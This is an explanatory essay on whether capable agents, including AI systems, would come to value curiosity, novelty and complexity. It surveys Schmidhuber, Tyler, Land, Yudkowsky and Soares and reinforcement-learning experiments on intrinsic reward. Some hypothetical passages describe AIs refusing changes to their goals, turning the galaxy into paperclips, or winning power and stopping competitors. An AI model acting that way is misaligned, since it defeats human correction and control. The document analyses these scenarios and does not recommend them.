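# Whether advanced agents converge on curiosity, novelty-seeking and love of complexity

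## What does it mean to say that curiosity is convergent?

To say that curiosity is convergent is to claim that any sufficiently capable agent will come to value learning, exploration and rich structure, whatever it wanted at the start. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a company or an AI system. The claim matters most for whether we could count on an interesting future if AI systems replaced humanity. If any mind able to replace us would be curious, a world without people might still hold science, invention and things stranger than anyone has imagined. But if curiosity is a quirk of evolved animals, the AI systems might have no use for any of that once they had what they wanted.

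Some people advocate replacing humanity with AI. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, retells the story of Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), reported on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor". She calls such people "AI successionists", who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Émile P. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes that definition and objects that it obscures a larger group, who also want posthumans to take over but hope to become those posthumans themselves. David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay is the subject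 of Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, prefers the term "cheerful apocalyptics" and counts the AI researcher Richard Sutton among them. Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took the post to endorse replacement.

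Curiosity is a common reassurance, though not all of these people rest their case on it. Samuel's successionists talk more about AIs becoming our moral superiors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Their page *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists curiosity among the hopeful arguments they have heard over the years. The argument is that nothing truly intelligent would stay stuck in a rut or refuse to learn, so AIs must value novelty and the creative spirit.

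Alexander describes a hopeful future and a feared one. In the first, AIs spread through the galaxy, making art that humans could not follow, squabbling over politics and working on their own scientific questions. In the second, a paperclip maximiser (the field's stock example of a very capable agent with a trivial goal) turns the galaxy into paperclips and does research only when it improves the machinery. He expects something in between. In a distinction that recurs throughout the debate, he says that even the paperclip maximiser will want to study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, whereas art and music may come from social signalling or from accidents of the human brain, and an AI might have neither.

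### The basic terms

An agent values something *terminally* when it wants the thing for its own sake, and *instrumentally* when it wants the thing as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate instrumental value with opening car doors, which people do every day but wouldn't miss if they could get into cars some other way. The same activity can have either kind of value. One person may study Italian to get a job in Milan, and another because she loves the language. Two months in, they may look much alike, but if the job falls through, only the second still has her original reason to study.

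A trait is *convergent* when agents that start out very different end up with it anyway. "Curiosity is convergent" can mean that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to be curious, just as a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants a yacht both have a reason to get money. AI researchers reason in the same way about staying in operation and gathering resources, which help with almost any goal. It can also mean that almost any process able to produce a very capable agent will produce a curious one, much as octopuses and humans evolved eyes separately because sight is useful in many lineages. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other.

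*Exploration* means trying options whose worth is uncertain, and *exploitation* means using the best option found so far. A visitor spending a week in an unfamiliar town chooses each evening between returning to a restaurant they liked and trying a new one. On the last night they have little reason to try a new one, since they will have no later dinners there if they like it. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts, minus the time, money or effort that learning it takes. Calling a restaurant to ask whether it is open takes a minute and may save a long walk.

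*Reinforcement learning* is training by *reward*. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. A program that receives a number after each move can likewise adjust itself until high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The number usually tracks success at a task, but researchers can add an *intrinsic reward* for exploring or learning as such. The standard formulation, which appears in *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning might take from human thinking, has the agent maximise the sum:

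total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

An agent rewarded only for novelty will seek new experiences. That doesn't settle whether the trained agent wants novelty, in the sense that it would keep seeking it after the rewards stopped.

A *superintelligence* is an agent far beyond human ability at nearly every kind of thinking. It would outperform the best humans in engineering, persuasion and research by the sort of margin that the program Stockfish has over the best human chess players. A *mature* superintelligence has also found nearly all the technology and knowledge useful to its goals. The hardest disagreements about curiosity concern mature superintelligences, because they may lack the obvious reasons to explore that a young agent has.

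### Curiosity, boredom and the love of complexity

Talk of AIs being "interested in things" tends to run three dispositions together.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defines the first of these, curiosity, as an intrinsic drive to explore, seek understanding and ask questions. It argues that today's AI agents explore without curiosity. In its example, an agent investigating a new material could generate a range of hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and record the failures. Or it could keep several rival hypotheses, work out what each candidate experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, run the most informative experiment and use the result to choose the next one. Both agents explore, but only the second is curious by the paper's criteria. Even so, an agent that only wanted to sell the strongest alloy might search in much the same way and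 stop once it found the alloy. An observer could not tell from the experiments which kind of agent was running them.

The second is a lasting taste for novelty and a matching aversion to repetition, though not to all repetition. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky points out that nobody wants to become bored with breathing, but playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be boring, even if the shade of the pixels changed each round. He suggests that an activity counts as new, roughly, when we can still learn something from it, which would tie boredom closely to curiosity. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment that this might be Yudkowsky's idea of boredom more than the human one. He said many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and those who buy a new car every year want status and don't expect to learn anything.

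Hanson's car buyers seek novelty without curiosity. The opposite case is an amateur astronomer who measures the same star every clear night for thirty years, eager for the answer and never tired of the routine. Engineers can also separate novelty-seeking from curiosity. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, designed a learning algorithm in which boredom and curiosity interact, and they attribute its effective exploration to that interaction. Novelty doesn't always lead to learning either, since a stream of random digits is always new but an observer learns nothing from it. *Causality in the human niche* cites evidence that people respond more to how fast their uncertainty shrinks than to the uncertainty itself.

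The third disposition, a love of complexity, is the desire for rich and intricate things to exist. Someone who gives money to protect a rainforest that she will never visit or read about has this desire without being curious about the forest or bored with anything else. A physicist who hopes to reduce the universe to one short equation is intensely curious, but she is trying to get rid of complexity. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne listed complexity among the things that trigger curiosity, along with novelty, surprise and incongruity. But a complex thing can stop triggering curiosity once it is understood. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is highly confident that AIs will be curious, wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that some of them will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". An AI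 that loved complexity would still want life to exist after fully understanding it.

### Four links in the claim

The argument from "capable minds are curious" to "the future will be interesting, and good" has four steps, and each could hold while the next fails.

1. Capable agents must explore. An agent that never investigates anything cannot work out how the world behaves, and so cannot steer it. Hardly anyone disputes this, Yudkowsky and Soares included. What remains open is how much of the work an agent must do by trial, and how much by thinking. An engineer who can calculate the load on a bridge need not build ten bridges and see which ones fall.

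2. Exploring becomes, or stays, a lasting disposition. This could come about because exploring never stops paying, so that even an agent with no love of it would carry on. Or a useful habit could harden into something the agent wants for itself. Robert Wilson, Nathaniel Daw and Jonathan Cohen, who study how people and animals trade exploration against exploitation, think it reasonable to suppose that information-seeking has acquired its own value in this way, through evolution or through individual development, and that acts which yield no information may have become unpleasant for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring might come out with instincts of that sort. They doubt that the instincts would look much like human curiosity, and they think an AI might well replace them with a more efficient calculation if it got the chance.

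3. The disposition yields a varied and complex world. A mathematician can satisfy a great deal of curiosity in a bare room. A curious AI might likewise confine its learning to one modest research operation and turn everything else into fuel. It might take apart whatever it studied. Much also depends on what the agent counts as different: in *In Praise of Boredom* Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom a new shade of pixel is change enough, and whose civilisation would look to humans like the same thing over and over.

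4. Such a world is good by standards that people could endorse. Alexander would be readier to accept successors who were conscious, who were distinct individuals, and who had not taken over by force. A galaxy of intricate machinery could fail on every count. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he adds that he does not quite know whether such a thing is possible.

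Since the hope depends on all four, its probability is a product, in which every factor after the first assumes that the earlier links have held:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gives each of the four factors 80% should put the whole at about 41%. The figures are invented, but they show that a person can find every step likely and still not be justified in relying on the conclusion. Even if a step fails, the future could still be interesting, because people might deliberately build AIs that value variety. The convergence claim is that AIs would come to value it without anyone designing them to. Yudkowsky disagrees in *Value is Fragile*, arguing that a wonderful and mysterious universe is something particular minds want, and that it comes about only if those minds work for it.

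One shortcut to showing that curiosity is convergent is to include it in the definition of an agent. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Eduard Kapelko (2026) defines an agent as a system that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity is a reward for meeting situations that the agent's model predicts badly. Empowerment is the agent's capacity to influence what happens next, measured as the most information that a sequence of its actions can carry about the resulting state. Kapelko finds that six goals that theorists regard as useful to almost any agent each fit one or both of these drives. But he assigns two of them, gathering resources and avoiding interference, to empowerment alone, and only self-preservation to both. He says the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". It also doesn't resolve the practical worry,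 because a system that was very good at gathering resources but had no curiosity might not count as an agent in Kapelko's sense, yet would be just as powerful.

### The main positions

Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, considers curiosity part of intelligence itself. He foresees "many curious AIs that invent their own goals", and in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* he predicts that their civilisation will spread across the galaxy to places humans cannot go. Tim Tyler, a persistent commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, calls boredom a universal instrumental value. He argues that getting stuck in repetition stops agents from reaching their goals, so almost any goal-directed system will acquire an aversion to it without being programmed to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent can explore by calculation, as a means to its goals, and stop when exploring no longer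 helps. They argue that a superintelligence with no taste for novelty could then settle on repeating the best pattern it had found.

Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to in their exchanges. Both accept that an efficient searcher avoids repeating its searches and has less reason to search once nothing new is left to find. Tyler thinks that reaching that point on the scale of a galaxy would take an extremely long time.

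Two other writers focus less on an agent's design than on the other agents around it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that unchecked competition among many powerful agents could eliminate play, art and other activities that don't help agents compete. Hanson also expects competition to keep shaping what our descendants value, but he is much less alarmed by this.

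## Why might every capable agent become curious?

Schmidhuber, Tyler and the philosopher Nick Land have each given a reason to expect curiosity, or something close to it, in any capable agent. Schmidhuber starts from what an agent needs to predict the world, Tyler from what it needs to search well, and Land from what a mind has to want to grow. Their conclusions differ in strength. An agent might explore only while exploring helps it, have a standing drive to keep exploring even when it can see no use for the result, or want knowledge, or the power to think, as an end in itself.

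### Compression progress

In Schmidhuber's theory, to explain something is to describe it more briefly. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the example of falling apples. One could record every apple's position at every instant in an enormous table. Newton's law of gravity replaces most of that table with a few symbols and some small corrections. General relativity shortened the record again by accounting for deviations that Newton's law left unexplained. Compression here means much the same as it does for a zip file, which takes up less space but still lets the user recover the original.

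He builds a curious agent from four instructions. The first is to store everything the agent senses and does, along with every reward it receives. He thinks even a brain could do this. A human life lasts about 3 billion seconds, and if half of the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses held six bits each, a person could store 100,000 bits for every second of life, comparable to a film of reasonable quality. The second is to use some of the agent's computing time to look for regularities that shorten the record. An agent that sees the sun rise every day can create one internal symbol for daylight instead of keeping the raw images of each morning.

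The other two instructions produce the curiosity. Whenever the agent finds a better way to compress its record, it receives a reward in proportion to the bits it has saved:

curiosity reward = bits the old method needs for the record − bits the new method needs for the same record

Both methods have to work on the same record, or the new one could look worse merely because there was more to store. Finally, a reinforcement learning system chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The agent, which until now has learned only from what came its way, starts looking for things it can learn from, as a scientist does when choosing an experiment.

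Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty and interest. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to a given observer is the one with the shortest description, given what that observer already knows. Someone who has seen many faces can store an average face and note only how each new one departs from it. A face close to the average then takes few bits, and on this theory it looks beautiful. Interest is the rate at which beauty increases:

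I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t)/∂t

Here D is the thing observed, B is its beauty to a particular observer at time t, and I is how interesting that observer finds it. Since beauty rises as the observer's description of D gets shorter, D is interesting while that description is shrinking.

Suppose a woman records whether a lamp is on or off in each of 1,000 seconds. The lamp repeatedly stays on for three seconds and then off for one, but she doesn't know that yet. At first she writes one bit per second. Then she notices that the lamp is on about three-quarters of the time, so she can use a code with fewer bits for the common case. Such a code needs at least 811 bits, plus a few more to state the proportion. Later she spots the cycle and shortens the whole record to "on, on, on, off, repeated 250 times", which might take 40 bits.

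| What she has worked out | Bits for the whole record | Bits saved by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | – |
| The lamp is on three-quarters of the time | about 820 | about 180 |
| It repeats a four-second cycle | about 40 | about 780 |
| Nothing more, however long she looks | about 40 | 0 |

The lamp is most beautiful to her once 40 bits are enough to describe it, and from then on it also bores her. The electrician who installed the timer would never have found the lamp interesting, because 40 bits would have been enough from the start.

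Schmidhuber thinks people choose music this way. Listeners learn nothing more from a song they have just heard ten times in a row, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds like noise to them, so they pick something in between. He suspects this is why Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, and why people who have studied it tend to like it more. He extends the idea to jokes, science and learning to juggle. While learning to keep three balls in the air, he watched himself in a mirror and noticed an idiotic grin each time he managed a little longer than before.

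### Dark rooms and white noise

The reward has to depend on progress because simpler rewards have absurd solutions. An agent rewarded for having a compressible record of its observations could sit in a dark room, where the record would take very few bits to store. If it were instead rewarded for surprise as Claude Shannon defined it in information theory, where less probable signals carry more information, it could sit in front of a screen of static, which is as surprising as a screen can be by that measure.

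Schmidhuber's rule rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of what it has observed. An agent watching the lamp across the street would earn no reward, and so be bored, if the lamp were either completely predictable or completely random. If the lamp never came on, the record would need only a few bits almost from the start, leaving nothing to save. If someone switched it by tossing a fair coin each second, a record of 1,000 seconds would need 1,000 bits however long the agent studied it.

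Schmidhuber's 1990 design rewarded the agent for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that it would learn wherever its errors were large. In 1991 he switched to this rule, which rewards improvement in the predictions, because an agent rewarded for errors will seek out whatever it can never learn to predict.

What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random, and a program that only counts how often digits follow one another would predict them no better than chance. But a very short program generates all of them, so an agent able to search for programs could greatly compress data that a weaker agent would give up on. Since the reward comes only after the learning, an agent also has to guess beforehand which data it will learn to compress further. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats interestingness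 as a rule of thumb for making that guess.

### From useful learning to a built-in drive

So far this explains only how to build a curious agent. The first step in arguing that all capable agents would become curious is Schmidhuber's claim that "*every* intelligent system interested in achieving future goals" should want to compress its history. Short explanations of the past usually depend on some regularity that will continue, so they help an agent predict the future, which is all it can affect. A captain with fifty years of tide tables knows when past tides were high. If the captain can reduce the tables to a rule about the moon and the sun, the rule also predicts tomorrow's tides. The rule is as useful for smuggling guns as for delivering medicine, and a paperclip maximiser with ships would want it too.

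*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) has a similar thesis about survival, that anything that keeps itself going in an uncertain environment with limited resources must compress in order to predict. According to the paper, a system that stayed viable in such conditions with only trivial reflexes would count against this. But the paper is about which internal models last, and it leaves the question of what reward drives exploration to Schmidhuber. An agent could satisfy the thesis by compressing whatever data happened to reach it, without looking for more.

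Schmidhuber's argument that useful compression leads to a curiosity drive also assumes that rewards are rare and computation is limited. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he says that an agent with no outside reward in sight, which he takes to be its usual situation, should learn how the world works in case the knowledge is useful later. For example, a robot that gets a reward only when it leaves a large building may take thousands of steps without any sign of whether it is doing well. A reward for learning the layout guides it in the meantime.

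Schmidhuber accepts that a clever enough agent could, in principle, discover the value of curiosity without a special reward for it. Theorists have described universal learners that could solve any well-defined problem given enough computing time, and he says such machines would discover whether curiosity was useful in their environment and behave accordingly. But this might take an astronomically long time. He therefore assumes that designers should build curiosity into machines with limited computation, so that the machines don't have to learn its value from scratch. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent.

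If that premise is right, the argument supports a lasting drive toward curiosity in agents that are short of computation and seldom get rewards. We should then expect many animals to have evolved this drive, and sensible engineers to build it into their machines. Schmidhuber reports that curiosity rewards sped up the collection of ordinary rewards in his own experiments, though later experiments by others are a better guide to how general this effect is.

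Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity into agents because a limited agent couldn't be relied on to arrive at it by reasoning. This premise gives weaker support to the idea that curiosity would appear without being built in. His argument therefore bears on which processes tend to produce curious agents, and much less on whether an arbitrary goal will make an agent curious. The reason for building curiosity in also weakens as computing power becomes more plentiful. It is strongest for a mouse or a small robot and weakest for a mature superintelligence, which would have enough computing power to work out afresh whether each investigation was worthwhile.

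### Boredom as a tool

Tyler argues that nobody has to build curiosity into an agent, because getting stuck in repetition would keep it from its goals. An agent that has to do science, develop technology and build spaceships will realise that it must try different things, and will come to avoid repetition for the same sort of reason that it comes to want energy and materials.

Suppose a man has lost his keys in one of 50 drawers. If he opens drawers at random and forgets which ones he has tried, he will need 50 attempts on average, compared with 25.5 if he never opens the same drawer twice. Avoiding repeats saves him nearly half the work whatever he wants the keys for, and it doesn't require him to enjoy variety.

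Tyler thinks human boredom is a rough version of this policy that evolved in creatures with limited resources. That would explain why boredom is selective. People rarely get bored with food or sex, because these stay rewarding and essential however often people return to them. Similarly, he says a gold-mining agent would get bored of unprofitable scientific research but not of digging holes. On this view, boredom is a signal that the agent has used up the opportunities where it is and should try elsewhere. He suggests that boredom evolved to be unpleasant so that doing nothing would feel worse than getting up.

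One reader objected that this was like saying an efficient optimiser feels hunger whenever it needs to eat. Tyler replied that it doesn't matter whether the agent feels bored, because the dispute is about whether agents with purely instrumental boredom would create a worthless future, and that depends on what they do. This is fair as far as behaviour goes, but it means his argument could succeed completely even if no agent minds repetition.

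Another reader suggested that curiosity and a desire to do what works would be better motives than an aversion to repetition. Her example was a professional poker player who has been losing for a year but may be right to keep playing the best known strategy. An agent that simply disliked repeating itself would abandon that strategy. An agent that used boredom as Tyler recommends would have to judge whether its method was bad or just unlucky, which would require estimating how much it could still learn by trying something else. That estimate would then serve most of the purpose Tyler gives to boredom.

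His argument makes a strong case that an agent would explore when exploring is useful, and would avoid pointless repetition while there is still something to search for. It gives the agent no reason to keep exploring once it has found what it was looking for. The gold miner is an awkward example for anyone who wants to show that agents would value exploration for its own sake, because the miner's boredom sends it back to digging. It would give up science and keep digging for as long as that produced gold. Tyler's reply, that a galaxy would take extremely long to exhaust, postpones the end of exploration, perhaps enormously, but doesn't make exploration something the agent wants for its own sake.

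### Nick Land and the will to think

Land, a philosopher who wrote about AI on his blog *Outside in*, rejects the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, even making paperclips. Most people who accept the thesis also accept that agents with different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity, which Land calls "Omohundro drives".

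In a passage that Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land argues that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", meaning that a mind ultimately has nothing else to want. His evidence is that nature has never produced a terminal value "except through hypertrophy [overgrowth] of an instrumental value". For example, animals needed sex to reproduce, and people now want it even when using birth control. Land concludes that the drive to become more intelligent will outgrow the rest, because better thinking helps an agent pursue everything else.

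Land also has an argument about choice, which he calls the "will to think". In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill anyone and can see that the pill would lead him to do it. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken it could think the changes through. Refusing this pill means trusting his present values over a better mind's judgement of what to value. Land thinks nobody can defend that refusal by reasoning without conceding the authority of reason. He adds that, in a contest, minds that choose to think more will beat those that hold back.

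A recent defender of Land also argues that a goal like making paperclips would create extra work for a superintelligence. "Paperclip" is an everyday human notion, so each time the agent overhauled its theory of physics, it would have to work out again what counted as one. It would also have to protect that definition while the rest of its mind changed. A rival that simply wanted greater capability would avoid this work, though the work might be trivial for an agent that can redesign a planet. The defender concedes that an AI with a stupid goal might win power first and then stop anyone from competing.

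If all of this is sound, it would establish a terminal value, which neither Schmidhuber's argument nor Tyler's can do. That value would be intelligence, however, which is close to curiosity but not the same. An agent that wanted above all to think better would study computer design and the mathematics it needed, but it might have no interest in the history of the planet it was taking apart unless that history made it smarter. Land also does not offer the conclusion as reassurance for humans. According to *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he calls human priorities and attachments "monkey business".

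The historical evidence gives Land only limited support. Yudkowsky rejects Land's conclusion but agrees that means can become ends, and in *In Praise of Boredom* he says that evolution gave humans their taste for novelty this way. Evolution also gave humans a taste for sugar this way, and that is not one of the drives Omohundro lists. The evidence shows that instrumental values sometimes become terminal, but not which ones will. It also comes entirely from evolution, whereas engineers can train a system directly towards a goal that was never a means to anything.

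The pill argument also has a gap. A critic pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options, since he could look for another way of becoming more intelligent that was less likely to wreck his values, or first try to work out what preserving them would mean. There is no contradiction in using reason to decide how much to change his own mind, even if he decides against becoming more intelligent.

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Land's position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She has some sympathy with this view, and thinks that an agent's goals do shift as its understanding improves. But the standard theories of ideal rationality don't support full convergence. Probability theory gives rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but two ideal reasoners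 can still disagree forever about a proposition that no evidence bears on. Expected utility theory gives rules for pursuing a set of preferences consistently, but not for choosing which preferences to have. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips could therefore satisfy both theories perfectly.

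## Does an agent need a drive to explore, or only a calculation?

An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips still has to find out how to make them well. Sooner or later it must choose between running the machine it has and stopping to test another design. The answer depends on the value of information, an idea that Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trace to Ronald Howard's work in 1966:

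value of information = expected payoff of the best choice after learning − expected payoff of the best choice now − cost of learning

Suppose a machine has two levers. The first always pays 0.6. The second, which nobody has tried, pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with even odds. An agent with 100 pulls left can stay with the first lever and collect 60. If someone told it for free which kind of lever the second was, it would collect 100 half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average, so the answer is worth 20. But the only way to get the answer is to spend a pull. That costs nothing if the lever pays 1, and 0.6 if it pays 0, so 0.3 on average. Testing is therefore worth 19.7 more than not testing:

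½ × 100 + ½ × (0 + 99 × 0.6) = 79.7

With one pull left, the agent would have no later pulls in which to use what it learns. Testing the second lever would bring 0.5 on average, less than the certain 0.6 from the first, so the agent should not test it. With two pulls left, testing is better, with an expected total of 1.3 against 1.2.

The agent needs odds on the payouts, a count of its remaining pulls and a preference for more payout over less. It doesn't need to feel anything about the second lever. Amayuelas and colleagues wouldn't call it curious, because their definition excludes any system that chooses solely by task reward.

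To calculate the value of exploring, the agent has to foresee that it will act differently depending on what it finds. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 units of reward a bite. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of being worth 150 a bite and is otherwise worth nothing. Each trip between the plants subtracts 5 units, and each step of delay makes a reward count for 5% less. Staying on the weed for ever is worth 420 in total. Going to look, and coming back if the bush is worthless, is worth 600, even though an average bite of the bush is worth only 15.

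A caterpillar that assumed it would follow the same plan whatever it found would value moving to the bush at only 280, and would never leave the weed. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many standard learning algorithms make roughly this mistake, because planning through everything one might learn usually takes far too much computation. They think rewards for novelty are popular with engineers because they stand in for a term that these algorithms leave out.

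### The odd patch of dirt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can investigate by calculating the value of information, without delighting in discovery. They agree that a mind with no interest in new information would fail. But they see a false dilemma in a common argument for curious AI, which assumes that a mind without this delight would never investigate anything and might die because of some fact it never learned. The argument concludes that a smart AI without the delight would add it to itself.

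The calculation is harder when nobody can foresee the benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who notices a discoloured patch of ground, digs for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. The textbook calculation adds up what each possible answer would be worth, but a person walking past some dirt has no list of possible answers. Yet people don't dig everywhere. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes them very curious and discoloured soil makes them slightly curious, but waking up with a hand still attached to the wrist doesn't interest them at all. Evolution tuned these reactions according to what had been useful before.

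Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn to explore without feeling curious. It could notice that information often turns out to be useful for unforeseen reasons, estimate how often this happens with each kind of oddity, and set a policy. It would always investigate squawking, but would dig in odd soil only when digging took little effort. If one odd patch in 10,000 hid something worth £5,000, a look would be worth 50p on average, so the agent should look whenever looking cost less than that.

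This policy depends on the future resembling the past, so it would give little guidance about an unprecedented kind of discovery. But human curiosity has the same weakness, since it also comes from past cases, and very old ones. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied with the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts, while students today are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful. Curiosity also makes people spend hours on puzzle games. Its main advantage over calculation may be speed. Someone who hears squawking is already on the way to the bathroom, whereas the calculating agent needs time and computing power for its estimate.

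### Why a calculating agent wouldn't add the drive

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose only goal is to make as many titanium cubes as possible. Someone urges it to take up curiosity because discovery feels wonderful. They grant that the AI could correctly predict that it would enjoy the change and never want to go back. But it would also predict that its future self would spend some resources on enjoyment, leaving fewer for cubes. Since it chooses whatever leads to the most cubes, it declines. In a similar thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he, too, judges the change by the goals he has now.

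Unlike Land's pill, which offered more intelligence, the curiosity pill offers nothing useful to the cube-maker, which already investigates whenever investigating helps. Yudkowsky and Soares compare taking it to a chess grandmaster trying to become sentimentally attached to pawns. The grandmaster would then hesitate to sacrifice a pawn when that was the winning move. Even an AI that cared about feeling good would have no reason to make the feeling depend on discovery, since it could feel good all the time.

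This is a strong argument about an agent that already calculates well. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that every AI will be one.

### What a limited agent gains from a taste for novelty

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied agents that calculate badly. They distinguished the objective by which a designer judges an agent from the internal reward the agent tries to maximise, though engineers usually treat the two as one. Then they searched for the internal reward that made the agent do best by the designer's objective.

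In their foraging task, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's objective is to have the bird eat as many worms as possible. The internal reward could combine a payment for eating with a payment for doing something the bird had not done lately:

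internal reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating the action immediately earns nothing for novelty, and repeating it after ten steps earns 90% of the full amount.

In one version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it. It also had no record of which corridors it had just checked. Sorg and colleagues ran each kind of bird for 200,000 steps, 200 times over, with these results:

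| Bird | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on novelty (b) | Worms per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 steps |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 170 steps |
| Plain objective | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, tests simulated birds that forage for worms over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. Birds with the best internal reward ate about 409 worms, birds that moved at random ate about 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one. The paper explains that once a bird in the last group finds a worm in some spot, its model keeps predicting food there, so the bird gets stuck.

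The unbounded bird had no taste for novelty. It remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal and planned accordingly, and it kept exploring all its life because the worm kept moving. It caught about 50% more worms than the novelty-loving bird, though the love of novelty was still a fairly good substitute for memory in this task.

In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Looking 8 steps ahead was always enough to find a route to a meal in this grid. With less foresight, the bird could be too far from the worm to plan a route to it, and the novelty bonus kept it moving systematically until a meal came within range. At some depths, the bonus helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the planning depth reached 8, the bonus added nothing, because a bird that cared only about worms already behaved perfectly.

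The novelty reward stopped helping there because that bird lacked only foresight. The bird that couldn't see the worm had unlimited foresight and still needed the reward. More planning power therefore makes a drive to explore unnecessary only if the drive was compensating for poor planning.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward, and that the gains shrink as the limits loosen. The planning results fit this, but come from one small grid, and the researchers offer no proof. Singh and colleagues quote a similar claim about evolution by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best by wanting only to maximise its descendants. Wanting food and sex for their own sake helps creatures that lack this understanding.

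Singh and colleagues also showed that selecting agents only for how much they eat can produce a taste for play. Their agent lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which held no food for the first half of its life. They tried 54,000 internal reward functions and judged each only by how much the agent ate. The best one gave a higher reward for being hungry beside a box the agent was opening than for being hungry elsewhere. The agent therefore practiced opening boxes before there was any food in them, and was ready when the food arrived. Other reward functions made agents play with the boxes even more, but those agents didn't stop to eat enough.

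These results support the idea that limited agents do better with extra motives, but they are much weaker evidence that the extra motive must be curiosity. In a third kind of grid, Sorg and colleagues put a dark room in the middle, where the bird's sense of location failed. The plain bird kept walking in and out of the same side, expecting that it would sometimes emerge on the other. The best internal reward put a small positive weight on unfamiliar actions (0.047) and a large negative one on situations that the bird's model predicted badly (−0.963). With this reward, the bird learned to go the long way round, whereas a curious bird would have been drawn to the dark room. It caught 0.0895 worms per step, against 0.0138 for the plain bird and 0.0903 for the best possible route. In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Sorg compares this aversion to anxiety.

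### When the extra reward distorts behaviour

An extra reward can also change what an agent ends up doing for the worse. Lidayan and colleagues worked out when this can happen. Suppose each state of knowledge has a score, φ, for how desirable it is to be in. If the extra reward at each step is the change in this score, then over a lifetime the gains and losses cancel:

extra reward at each step = γ × φ(knowledge after) − φ(knowledge before)

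where γ is the agent's discount on later rewards. All that survives the cancelling is the score the agent started with, which it can't affect. So the extra reward can guide an agent while it learns without changing which way of learning is best. Lidayan and colleagues proved that only rewards of this form are always safe. For any other kind, there is some environment in which the reward makes a worse strategy look like the best one.

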